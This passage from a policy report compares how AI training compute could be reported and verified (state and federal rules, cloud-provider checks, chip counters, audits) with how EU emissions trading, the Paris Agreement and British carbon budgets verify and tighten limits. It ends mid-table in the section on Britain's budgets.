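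The state laws are reasonable for their purpose, since a safety official learns more from an incident report than from a FLOP count. But neither law will produce data on how much compute AI developers use, so a legislature that wants to adjust its threshold will have to rely on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's.

### The federal rule of 2024

The US government came close to collecting such data. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the largest models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It had two triggers:

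- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

A company would have notified the bureau every quarter if it had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training activities, protection against theft, ownership of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to be affected.

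Under the cluster trigger, the owner of a cluster above the threshold would have to report the hardware even if it claimed that every run was small. Crossing the threshold takes more than 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The hypothetical cluster reaches only 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about a sixth of the threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the two triggers are well matched. The network condition excludes data centres whose chips can't work together quickly enough to train one large model.

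President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule. No federal authority has since collected the quarterly reports the proposed rule described.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer sends | Compute figure | Energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for notification; most general-purpose models for documentation | Notification; documentation on request | Yes | On request |
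| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; risk summaries | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; ownership statement | No | No |
| Federal proposal, 2024 | Run of 10²⁶ operations, or cluster of 10²⁰ per second | Quarterly notice; answers to questions | Through the questions | Not specified |

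### Reports from cloud providers

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar duties for cloud providers that rent out large amounts of AI computation. Providers would verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold, keep records and report the highest-risk cases to the government. Ordinary customers, who rent a few chips or host a website, would notice no change.

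*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes cloud providers as intermediaries that can keep records for a regulator, help it check developers' statements, secure models against theft and cut off customers that break the rules. Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing, including who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long. They can do this without looking at the customer's code or training data.

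In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal was about national security, so it left out domestic customers, and a regulator could not have used it to measure how much computation American developers used. The department had not finalised it either when Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions.

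A reporting duty for cloud providers needs a threshold in chip-hours, since they can't count their customers' FLOP. If every chip ran at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 million chip-hours, which the invented developer uses in a little over seven days. At 40% utilisation, it would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 18 days. A threshold of 2.8 million would catch every run that could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but also many that didn't. Raising it to 6.9 million would reduce false alarms but miss developers that use their chips more efficiently than average.

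Neither threshold separates training from inference. A company that answers customers' questions with 16,000 chips would cross the lower threshold every week, as would a weather service using the same number. A cloud provider can sometimes identify training by how much the chips communicate, since training a large model keeps thousands of them exchanging results. But reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating attempts, looks much more like inference. Regulators should therefore treat a cloud provider's report as a reason to question the customer, not as proof that the customer has trained a model.

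Customers can also divide their work. If the hypothetical developer rented a quarter of its chip-hours from each of four cloud providers, each would see 2.1 million, below even the lower threshold. The developer could train on one cluster for a few days, copy the saved model to the next and continue. Training on all four at once would be slow, because the links between clusters are much slower than those inside a building. A regulator can catch this only if the cloud providers report customers well below the threshold and identify them the same way, so that it can add up the chip-hours. Subsidiaries and resellers complicate this, so a bank-style check of who ultimately owns the customer is useful.

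A bigger gap in reporting by cloud providers is that it misses companies that own their chips, including some of the largest developers. These companies have no supplier who could file a second report on their chip use. With a cluster register like the one in the 2024 proposal, the regulator would at least know how many chips they have. The register would also cover cloud providers' clusters, so a country that can pass only one of the two measures should probably start with the register.

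### A model form

A useful form can be short, because the developer already has most of the figures. The developer should make a first filing, with estimates, before the main training run and a final one when it releases the model. The cloud provider would confirm the customer's identity, the chips, the chip-hours and the energy on a separate return. The table's entries for the invented run assume that the developer counts the original run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and does no further training.

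| Field | Entry for the invented run | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and any base model | New model, no base | Links later versions and prevents double counting |
| Training compute, with method and range | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the architecture, ±30% | Shows whether the model is above the threshold and how close it is |
| Compute by stage, including work left out | All in the main run | Allows recalculation if the counting rules change |
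| Active parameters and training tokens | 200 billion; 10 trillion | Allows a calculation from the architecture |
| Chip type, number and dates | 16,000 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s; 21.7 days | Allows a second calculation from the hardware |
| Chip-hours from each cloud provider | 8.3 million from one provider | Can be compared with the cloud provider's return |
| IT energy and PUE, each marked as metered or estimated | 11.7 GWh, metered; 1.2, metered | Separates the developer's choices from the building's efficiency |
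| Location and on-site generation | One site; none | Allows emissions to be calculated and links the run to the data centre's filing |
| Inference energy, updated yearly | None before release | Covers the larger part of AI's computation |
| Missing data and who holds it | None | Tells the regulator whom to ask, where the EU form accepts a gap |

The parameter and token counts are the most sensitive entries, because they could show a competitor how the developer designed the model. A regulator could leave them in the developer's files and request them only if the compute figure is inconsistent with the chip-hours. The other fields are of little use unless the developer files them every time, because a regulator can only request figures for a model it knows exists.

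## Checking whether the reports are true

Somebody has to check what companies report. The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has checked emissions reports every year since 2005. Large emitters must surrender one allowance, from a limited supply, for each tonne of CO₂ they emit, so each tonne they leave out of a report saves them money.

### The ETS year

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, except for the June deadline, which comes from the operator calendar of Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA.

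| When | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Before the year starts | Gets its monitoring plan approved |
| January to December | Measures its emissions as the plan describes |
| By 31 March | Submits its emissions report, checked by an accredited verifier |
| By 30 June | Explains how it will fix any problems the verifier left open |
| By 30 September | Surrenders allowances for the previous year's emissions |

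The monitoring plan sets out which fuels, meters, laboratory tests and formulas the operator will use. The regulator approves the plan in advance, so the operator can't see the results first and then pick the method that gives the lowest total. AI developers in the EU can choose how to count their compute without anyone's approval.

The rules also limit how uncertain a measurement may be. For the amount of fuel burned in a year, tier 1 allows an uncertainty of ±7.5%, tier 2 ±5%, tier 3 ±2.5% and tier 4 ±1.5%. Larger plants normally have to meet the highest tier unless that is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Some processes have looser limits. For example, aluminium smelters that measure their own emission factors for certain fluorine gases are allowed ±15%, according to the monitoring regulation on EUR-Lex (2025).

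A separate regulation sets out the verifier's job (EUR-Lex, 2025). The verifier first works out where errors are most likely, then looks for gaps and odd jumps in the data. It traces figures back to the original readings, recalculates them, compares them with outside records and visits the site to look at the meters. Someone who took no part in this work reviews it before the verifier issues an opinion.

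The materiality limit is 5% of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for bigger plants. Operators have to correct every error the verifier points out, even if it is below the limit. The verifier can also treat such an error as material if its nature or the circumstances justify it.

An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. The authorities also publish its name. If an operator has no satisfactory report by the deadline, the regulator estimates the emissions itself and errs on the high side. By contrast, the EU's documentation form for AI models lets a developer with missing energy data leave the field empty.

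Some reports don't need a verifier. Aircraft operators that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, generates from its own flight data. The operator doesn't control that data, so a second check would add little.

### Chemistry and invoices

The system works largely because burning a tonne of carbon completely produces 3.67 tonnes of CO₂, regardless of the furnace or who runs it. A power station that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal with a carbon content of 65% therefore emits about 238,000 tonnes of CO₂. At the highest tier, uncertainty in the amount of coal could change that figure by about 3,600 tonnes in either direction, well within the materiality limit of 11,900 tonnes.

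Operators can also use chemistry to calculate emissions that don't come from fuel. Heating limestone to make cement or glass releases 0.44 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of calcium carbonate. For plants where carbon leaves in the product as well as through the chimney, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) provides a mass balance, in which the operator calculates the carbon in everything that enters and leaves the site. Any carbon that enters but doesn't leave in a product has either been emitted or added to stock.

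Verifiers can also check fuel use against suppliers' invoices. To hide a tenth of its emissions, the power station would have to hide 10,000 tonnes of coal that a supplier delivered and billed for, and the supplier has no reason to understate the delivery. For airlines, verifiers compare the fuel an airline says it burned with the fuel it bought, and its list of flights with air traffic records.

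One ETS rule could apply to AI with little change. When one plant pipes CO₂ to another, both may measure it, and the verifier checks whether the uncertainty of the two meters can explain the difference between their readings. A regulator could run the same check on the chip-hours that a developer and its cloud provider report.

### What carries over to AI

Electricity reporting can follow most of this approach. Commercial meters are accurate to within a percent or two, utilities send bills, and a verifier can inspect the wiring. A 5% materiality limit would be realistic for the invented run's 11.7 GWh of IT energy, allowing an error of about 0.6 GWh.

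Computation is much harder to check because chips, unlike coal, aren't used up. A developer that buys 16,000 chips still has 16,000 after the run, and the invoice doesn't show how heavily they were used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the possible range of utilisation at below 1% to around 90%. Over a year, the hypothetical cluster could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 1% or 4.5 × 10²⁶ at 90%. The carbon content of coal varies far less, and a laboratory can test a sample from the delivery, whereas nobody can sample a chip's past utilisation.

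A compute verifier has to find out what a chip's operations were for as well as how many there were, because an operation counts towards training compute only if it contributed to the model in one of the ways the rules recognise. A tonne of CO₂, by contrast, counts the same whatever the electricity was used for.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

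### Nine ways to check

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to establish both that the declared computation is what the developer says it is and that there is no large undeclared computation, in either known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

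Their study is about rival governments checking each other, which is the hardest case. A domestic regulator can demand documents, enter buildings and fine companies that lie. Ansari argues that protection against commercial companies only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Some technical problems that would make a treaty unworkable are therefore tolerable in a national reporting scheme.

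Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The readiness column below follows Ansari's rating for each mechanism that has one.

| Check | What it can prove | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic plausibility checks | Reported figures contradict each other | None beyond the filing | Now |
| Utility bills | Grid electricity delivered to the building | Low for yearly totals, higher for monthly ones | Now |
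| Chip purchase records | The most computation a company could perform | Size of its chip fleet | Trade data now; full registry near-term |
| Cloud logs | Customer, chips and chip-hours | Customer's pattern of use, but not its code or data | Now, with a cooperative provider |
| Third-party audit | How the developer arrived at its figure | High, since the auditor sees run logs and design details | Methods exist, but no accredited compute verifiers |
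| Site inspection | Chips, meters and generators present that day | Building layout and equipment | Now, but labour-intensive |
| Satellite images | A large site exists, and its rough size | Almost none | Now, as a supplement |
| Power sensors | When chips are busy | Timing of training runs | Now for rough detection |
| Checks built into chips | Number of operations, perhaps also which program ran | Low if the security holds | Research needed |

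#### Records that already exist

A plausibility check can test whether declared compute matches six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and whether it implies a believable chip utilisation. It can also divide energy by chip-hours to get the average power per chip. If the hypothetical developer entered 117 GWh instead of 11.7, each chip would appear to draw 14 kilowatts instead of 1.4, and the form could require a correction before accepting the filing.

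A company that lies carefully can make all the figures on one form agree, so these checks are more useful when the figures come from different companies. This is the main reason to collect utility bills.

A utility bill would be misleading for a data centre that generates its own electricity, but the regulator could rely on checks made under the ETS, which covers sites whose equipment can burn fuel at a rate above 20 megawatts of heat. Running the invented cluster on the site's own gas turbines would take about 27 megawatts of electricity. Turbines burn more than one megawatt of fuel for each megawatt of electricity they produce, so the site would be over the limit and a verifier would already be checking its gas invoices.

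Purchase records help regulators find undeclared chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. A registry could give each chip an identity number and record its owner from manufacture to disposal. Ansari compares this to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, and considers it a near-term option.

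A registry also has to record where the chips are. To check a chip's location, a server can send it a cryptographic challenge and time the response. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Even a perfect registry, though, only gives an upper limit on a company's computation.

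#### Cloud logs

Cloud providers can log power draw and network traffic as well as the chip-hours they bill. Software can use the power and network data to estimate whether a customer is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

Even when jobs aren't disguised, a classifier with 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alerts if the runs it looks for are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year and 100 of them are training runs that a regulator wants to know about. If the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the 100 runs but also flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five out of six alerts are false.

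Cloud providers also differ from coal suppliers in that some have invested in the developers that rent their chips, so the two companies' interests may not be opposed.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a check that cloud providers could make before training starts. A developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm that notice before giving the developer access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. The check would prevent developers from forgetting to notify, but the compute figure in the notice would still be a forecast.

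#### Auditors, inspectors and staff

An audit is the only established method that examines the developer's own calculation. An auditor could read the run logs, check which work the developer left out and redo the arithmetic. This would show the auditor the model's parameter and token counts, so a developer will reasonably want the auditor to work on its premises and take away only the conclusion. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, whose memory could be wiped after the audit, but say it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough.

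The bigger obstacle is that there is no established profession to verify these reports yet. ETS verifiers need accreditation from a national body that can examine their working papers. Ansari relays a proposal for four levels of assurance in AI auditing, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections and taking hardware samples apart. Its proponents concede that the highest level isn't feasible yet. An audit of a single compute figure would be much smaller in scope and could start sooner.

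Site inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers, and look for unmetered cables and generators, but they can't see what the chips computed last month. Inspections are therefore best at confirming the hardware figures in a report. One visit during a long run would be enough to catch a developer that had declared 8,000 chips but was using 16,000.

Employees know things that inspectors can't find, and a large model can have hundreds of contributors. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 and Google's Gemini paper 1,254. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most ready to use of their six layers because they need no new technology, but they can't say how well these would work if a company kept a secret within a small, loyal group. Such secrecy is a serious worry with governments but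 a smaller one with companies, whose engineers change jobs often and may already work for a competitor when the regulator contacts them.

#### Watching from outside

Satellites can spot construction sites, cooling equipment and, with infrared cameras, waste heat. A regulator can use satellite images without the owner's permission, so they help it check that its list of data centres is complete. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement because an owner could disguise a data centre or spread the chips over several smaller ones.

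Power monitoring also works better for larger training runs. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to a figure Ansari cites, or an average of 150 kilowatts. The invented cluster uses about 150 times as much, which would be obvious on the grid connection, whereas BLOOM's use would be hard to distinguish from the other loads in a large building. Weather simulations and other scientific computing can produce a similar steady load, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power-based detection would mistake them for AI training.

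Meters closer to the chips give more detail. The UN board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the traffic between chips, both of which could be fitted to existing equipment. These devices could show when the chips were busy and how much data they exchanged, but not what they were calculating. Converting power into FLOP would require a model of how the particular program uses the chip, because power draw depends on the number format, the amount of data moved, the clock speed and the weather. Baker and colleagues cite the 1–2% daily variation in speed that Meta noticed while training Llama 3 as one effect of temperature.

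Precise monitoring might need a sensor on each chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but have a larger margin of error. Rack-level sensors are probably accurate enough for a reporting scheme that accepts compute estimates within 30%.

#### Counting inside the chip

Regulators could check compute reports against a chip's own count of its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant for debugging, and the software that reads them isn't secure against tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic regulation with cooperative companies. That seems a sensible first use, because a regulator could compare the counts with the developer's estimate long before anyone relied on them in court.

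A secure meter would need new hardware. In one design, each chip would contain 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use up to about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so a chip would have room for them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development started in 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

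Chips could also sign a certificate showing which program and data produced a model, without revealing either. This would tell regulators what the computing was used for as well as how much was used. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar security features, and that flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Experts asked by the UN board disagreed about whether hardware that rival states could trust is feasible. Some thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while others thought it was impossible.

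### A declaration that looks too low

Now suppose the hypothetical developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The cloud provider reports that 16,000 chips ran for 1.875 million seconds. At full speed they would have performed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator can calculate the utilisation that the declaration implies:

8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) = 27%

The usual utilization of 30% to 50% would give between 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of that range is above the threshold. But 27% is only slightly below the usual range, so the regulator has reason to ask about it but not to conclude that the report is false.

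Baker and colleagues describe a stricter test, which assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently. At 50% utilisation, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 4.4 million chip-hours. The cloud provider billed for 8.3 million, so the developer would have to account for the other 3.9 million. This test makes it hard to hide a second run, but an honest developer with slow software would fail it too. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the verifier assume an efficiency that developers can reach in practice, and help slower developers reach it.

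The regulator then checks the electricity bill, which shows 14.0 GWh. After subtracting the building's overhead, that works out at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the most these servers draw. Chips that spend much of their time waiting should use less, so the bill counts slightly against the declaration. It isn't conclusive, because a chip can draw full power while moving data or repeating calculations that the rules leave out.

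The regulator needs the run log. Training proceeds in steps, and in each one the model processes a batch of text and the developer's software adjusts the parameters. If the invented model, with its 200 billion parameters, processes 16 million tokens per step, each step takes 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The log would look different under each of the possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the log would show | Is 8 × 10²⁴ right? |
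|---|---|---|
| The software was slow | About 417,000 steps of 4.5 seconds | Yes |
| The chips repeated calculations to save memory | The same, with recomputation switched on | Yes |
| The chips also did other work | About 417,000 steps of 3 seconds, then 7 days of other jobs | Only if the other jobs don't count |
| The developer left out part of the training | 625,000 steps of 3 seconds | No, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

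The second explanation is quite likely. With full recomputation, the chips perform eight operations for every six that count, so their real utilisation would be 36%, which is ordinary. The third is the hardest to judge, because whether the other jobs count depends on what happened to their output.

Developers can edit their own logs, so a verifier needs something to compare them with. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. A verifier could choose one at random, restart the run from there and time 100 steps. At 3 seconds a step, this would take the full cluster five minutes and use about 1,300 chip-hours, less than 0.02% of the original run. If the steps took 3 seconds instead of the 4.5 in the log, the developer would have to explain the difference.

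The verifier can also check whether the restarted run arrives at nearly the same parameters as the next saved copy. This check, called proof-of-learning, provides evidence that the saved copies came from a real training process. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined developer might fake the results, and researchers are still working on tests to detect that. Ansari also classifies proof-of-learning as research. A simple timing test demands much less, and a company that forged weeks of consistent records would be taking a considerable risk because its own engineers could contradict them.

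Regulators must also decide how large an error has to be to matter. Under the Commission's 30% rule, a declaration of 8 × 10²⁴ is acceptable if the true figure is at most 1.04 × 10²⁵. A true figure of 1.2 × 10²⁵ fails because it is 50% higher than the declaration. But a flat percentage is a poor fit for a threshold, since an acceptable error can still hide that a model is above 10²⁵. It would be better to treat any error that moves a model across the threshold as material, much as ETS verifiers may treat small errors as material in special circumstances.

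### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request is also grounds for a fine, so a developer would be in more trouble for defending a false figure than for an honest miscalculation.

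Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. It may appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

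These powers are strong for testing what a model can do, but less useful for checking how much compute went into training it. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters exactly, which gives one of the two numbers in the architecture formula. The other, the number of training tokens, isn't stored in the finished model. Access to the hosting infrastructure may not help either, because a company may train a model in one data centre and run it in another.

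To get the run logs, the Commission would have to use its general power to request information, which applies to the model's developer. The act gives it no matching power to demand records from the cloud provider, whose chip-hour figures made the declaration look suspicious. To collect both sets of figures routinely, a regulator needs a law that covers both companies.

If the Commission finds against a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts who promise confidentiality can normally see the rest of the file. This should make cloud providers somewhat more willing to hand over customer records, since a competitor's staff won't be able to read them.

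The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects. A wrong FLOP figure alone would be very unlikely to meet that test.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A late investigation is only useful if the evidence still exists, but neither the act nor the implementing regulation specifies which run logs or saved copies a developer must keep.

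All these powers are for investigating a developer after the Commission becomes suspicious. In the ETS, a verifier checks nearly every report every year. The AI Act has no equivalent, so outsiders will probably never check most compute figures.

Regulators could start by requiring developers to keep the evidence, which would be cheap. A saved copy from which training can resume takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes for the invented model. A hundred copies and the training text would take up about 360 terabytes. The drives would cost $16,200 at the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes. Renting the chips for the run would cost about $16.7 million at their price of $2 an hour per chip, or about a thousand times as much as the drives.

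## How emissions regimes review and tighten their targets

An accurate report shows how much a company or country emitted last year, but governments still have to decide how much it may emit in later years. They have tried at least four ways of doing that. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. The EU ETS cap falls every year by a formula in the law. Britain sets five-year limits about twelve years ahead, on independent advice. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten its limits for all members with a single decision.

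### The Paris cycle

Every country in the Paris Agreement of 2015 files a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge whose form and size it chooses. Article 4 requires a new one every five years, and each "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The treaty uses "shall" for firm duties, so lawyers generally read "will" as a strong expectation rather than a firm duty. A country may also strengthen its pledge at any time. The treaty doesn't expressly forbid weakening one, and lawyers disagreed in 2017 about whether the United States could lower its pledge and stay in the agreement.

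| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | First global stocktake ends |
| 31 December 2024 | First transparency reports due |
| 10 February 2025 | Pledges for 2035 due |
| 31 December 2026 | Second transparency reports due |
| 2028 | Second global stocktake ends |
| 11 February 2030 | Next pledges due |

In the global stocktake, governments jointly assess the world's progress towards the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. They don't divide the shortfall among countries, so each government decides how the result should affect its next pledge.

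Countries file transparency reports every two years on their emissions and their progress towards their pledges, though the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to file. Outside experts review each report but are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is adequate. The country then answers questions from other governments.

A committee of twelve experts deals with compliance under the Paris Agreement. C2ES, an American climate think tank, lists four ways a case can start: a country refers itself, it fails to file or take part when it must, its reports contain significant and persistent inconsistencies, or the committee finds a problem common to many countries. The list does not include weak pledges or missed targets. The committee calls itself "non-adversarial and non-punitive", according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) article *Paris Agreement Implementation and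 Compliance Committee* (2026).

### Late pledges

Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the UN Environment Programme's 2025 report, reports that 95% of countries missed the February deadline for their 2035 pledges. By September only 64 countries had filed or announced one.

The committee opened 208 cases that year, 171 of them over missing pledges. Its *Report on the 17th meeting* (PAICC, 2026) shows that 149 of the 194 parties had filed by 10 July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for that November's UN climate summit, puts the count at 167 by 18 November. C2ES credits the committee with helping 106 countries to file. The committee's letters probably did some good, but some of the 106 would have filed anyway, because governments like to bring a pledge to the yearly summit and one took place in November 2025.

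Twelve countries had not answered any letters about their missing pledges or reports. Naming them in public is about the harshest thing the committee can do. It put off the decision on whether to name them in March, and in July its members disagreed and put it off again until September.

Countries must also "maintain" a pledge, and the committee found all 194 in compliance. A pledge counts as maintained until its period ends, and most of the older ones run to 2030, so a country that missed the 2025 deadline can still meet this requirement for years.

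Countries did better on reporting, and by July, 105 of the 119 with a firm deadline had filed everything the rules require. According to the November draft, countries had submitted 140 first transparency reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, so about 28 countries were still waiting for a review six weeks before their second report was due. The committee can also take up "significant and persistent" inconsistencies that reviewers find, but only if the country consents, and it hasn't yet agreed on what that phrase means.

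### What the 2035 pledges add up to

The UN climate secretariat adds up countries' climate pledges each year. Its 2026 report covers 127 documents from 154 parties, according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient', says UNFCCC* (2026). There are fewer documents than parties because the EU files one pledge for itself and its 27 members. If countries keep their pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below 2019 levels, or 9% if poorer countries also meet the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. A reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a 60% cut, and limiting it to 2°C would require 37%, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story.

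The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives a much larger cut, largely because it counts from 2025 rather than 2019. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), on that year's report, gives the cut as 11–15% by 2035. Emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, and at that rate they rose by 5% between 2019 and 2025. Measured from 2019, UNEP's range becomes roughly 7–11%, which is close to the other UN body's figure.

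UNEP also measures the gap between the pledges and a path to 1.5°C, and in 2026 it changed the path. The old path assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020, while the new one starts them in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it falls. The 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes on the new path and would have been 25 billion on the old one, according to UNEP's text as reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The difference of nine billion tonnes comes from the change of path, not from new pledges. UNEP published both figures, which is the right way to change a benchmark, but a reader who compares only the headline numbers from two years would mistake the change for progress.

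For judging the ratchet, the best comparison is between one round of pledges and the next. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* works out the yearly change in energy-related CO₂ that each round implies:

| Round of pledges | Implied change per year |
|---|---|
| First pledges, 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised pledges, around the Glasgow summit of 2021 | about −1% |
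| New pledges, to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if conditional targets are met |

Pledges seem to have tightened in one round and weakened in the next. This is partly because the IEA removed US pledges from the total after the United States left the agreement in January 2026. The two rounds also cover different periods, with the Glasgow pledges running to 2030 and the new ones to 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that rates national climate policies, avoids this mismatch by projecting warming to 2100. It puts warming at 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier.

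These totals combine very different pledges. The IEA finds that the pledges of advanced economies imply emissions cuts of 5.5% a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6% a year, slightly less than the 2.7% in their previous round. Many poorer countries pledge to stay below a forecast of their own emissions, and a generous forecast leaves them ample room to grow. Nigeria used to do this but now promises to cut emissions by 32.2% from their 2018 level by 2035. The new baseline tightens the target in a way the percentage alone doesn't show, because the 2018 figure is harder to inflate than a forecast.

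### The EU's falling cap

Article 9 of the ETS directive lowers the cap on allowances each year by a "linear reduction factor". The factor is a percentage of a fixed quantity, the average number of allowances issued per year in 2008–2012, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes every year. If the fixed quantity were 100 million tonnes and the factor 4.3%, the cap would fall by 4.3 million tonnes a year. That would be a cut of about 7% when the cap is 60 million tonnes and more than a fifth when it is 20 million.

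EU legislators have raised the factor in two rounds since they introduced it:

| Law adopted | Years | Factor | Target for ETS emissions, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2013–2020 | 1.74% | −21% by 2020 |
| 2018 | 2021–2023 | 2.2% | −43% by 2030 |
| 2023 | 2024–2027 | 4.3% | −62% by 2030 |
| 2023 | From 2028 | 4.4% | −62% by 2030 |

The latest increase in the factor took almost two years. The European Commission proposed it in July 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in spring 2023, in time for the 2024 cap. They also removed 90 million allowances from the 2024 cap and 27 million from the 2026 cap, because a higher factor alone would have lowered the cap too slowly to reach the 2030 target. Under the directive's review clause, the Commission must report with each global stocktake under the Paris Agreement on whether the EU needs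 further measures, including a different factor.

A falling cap has little effect if it starts too high. Factories produced less after the 2008 financial crisis and needed fewer allowances. By 2013, companies held about two billion spare allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price stayed below €10 for most of the next few years. The EU responded with a market stability reserve, which since 2019 has adjusted the supply of allowances without a new political decision each time. The reserve takes some allowances off the market when the surplus exceeds 833 million and releases some when the surplus drops below 400 million. Under a companion rule, the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances in the reserve at the start of 2023.

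In 2019, emissions from the plants in the scheme were about 35% below their 2005 level, well past the 21% target for 2020. Beating the target by that much a year early suggests that it was too easy. By 2024, emissions were about half their 2005 level.

EU legislators can weaken the scheme by the same procedure they use to tighten it. In 2023 they decided to raise €20 billion to replace Russian gas, partly by auctioning allowances several years early. This left the total number of allowances unchanged but allowed more emissions in the near term.

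### Britain's carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the British government to set a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period. It must do so by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period begins. The sixth budget, for 2033–2037, shows how the steps follow each other:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
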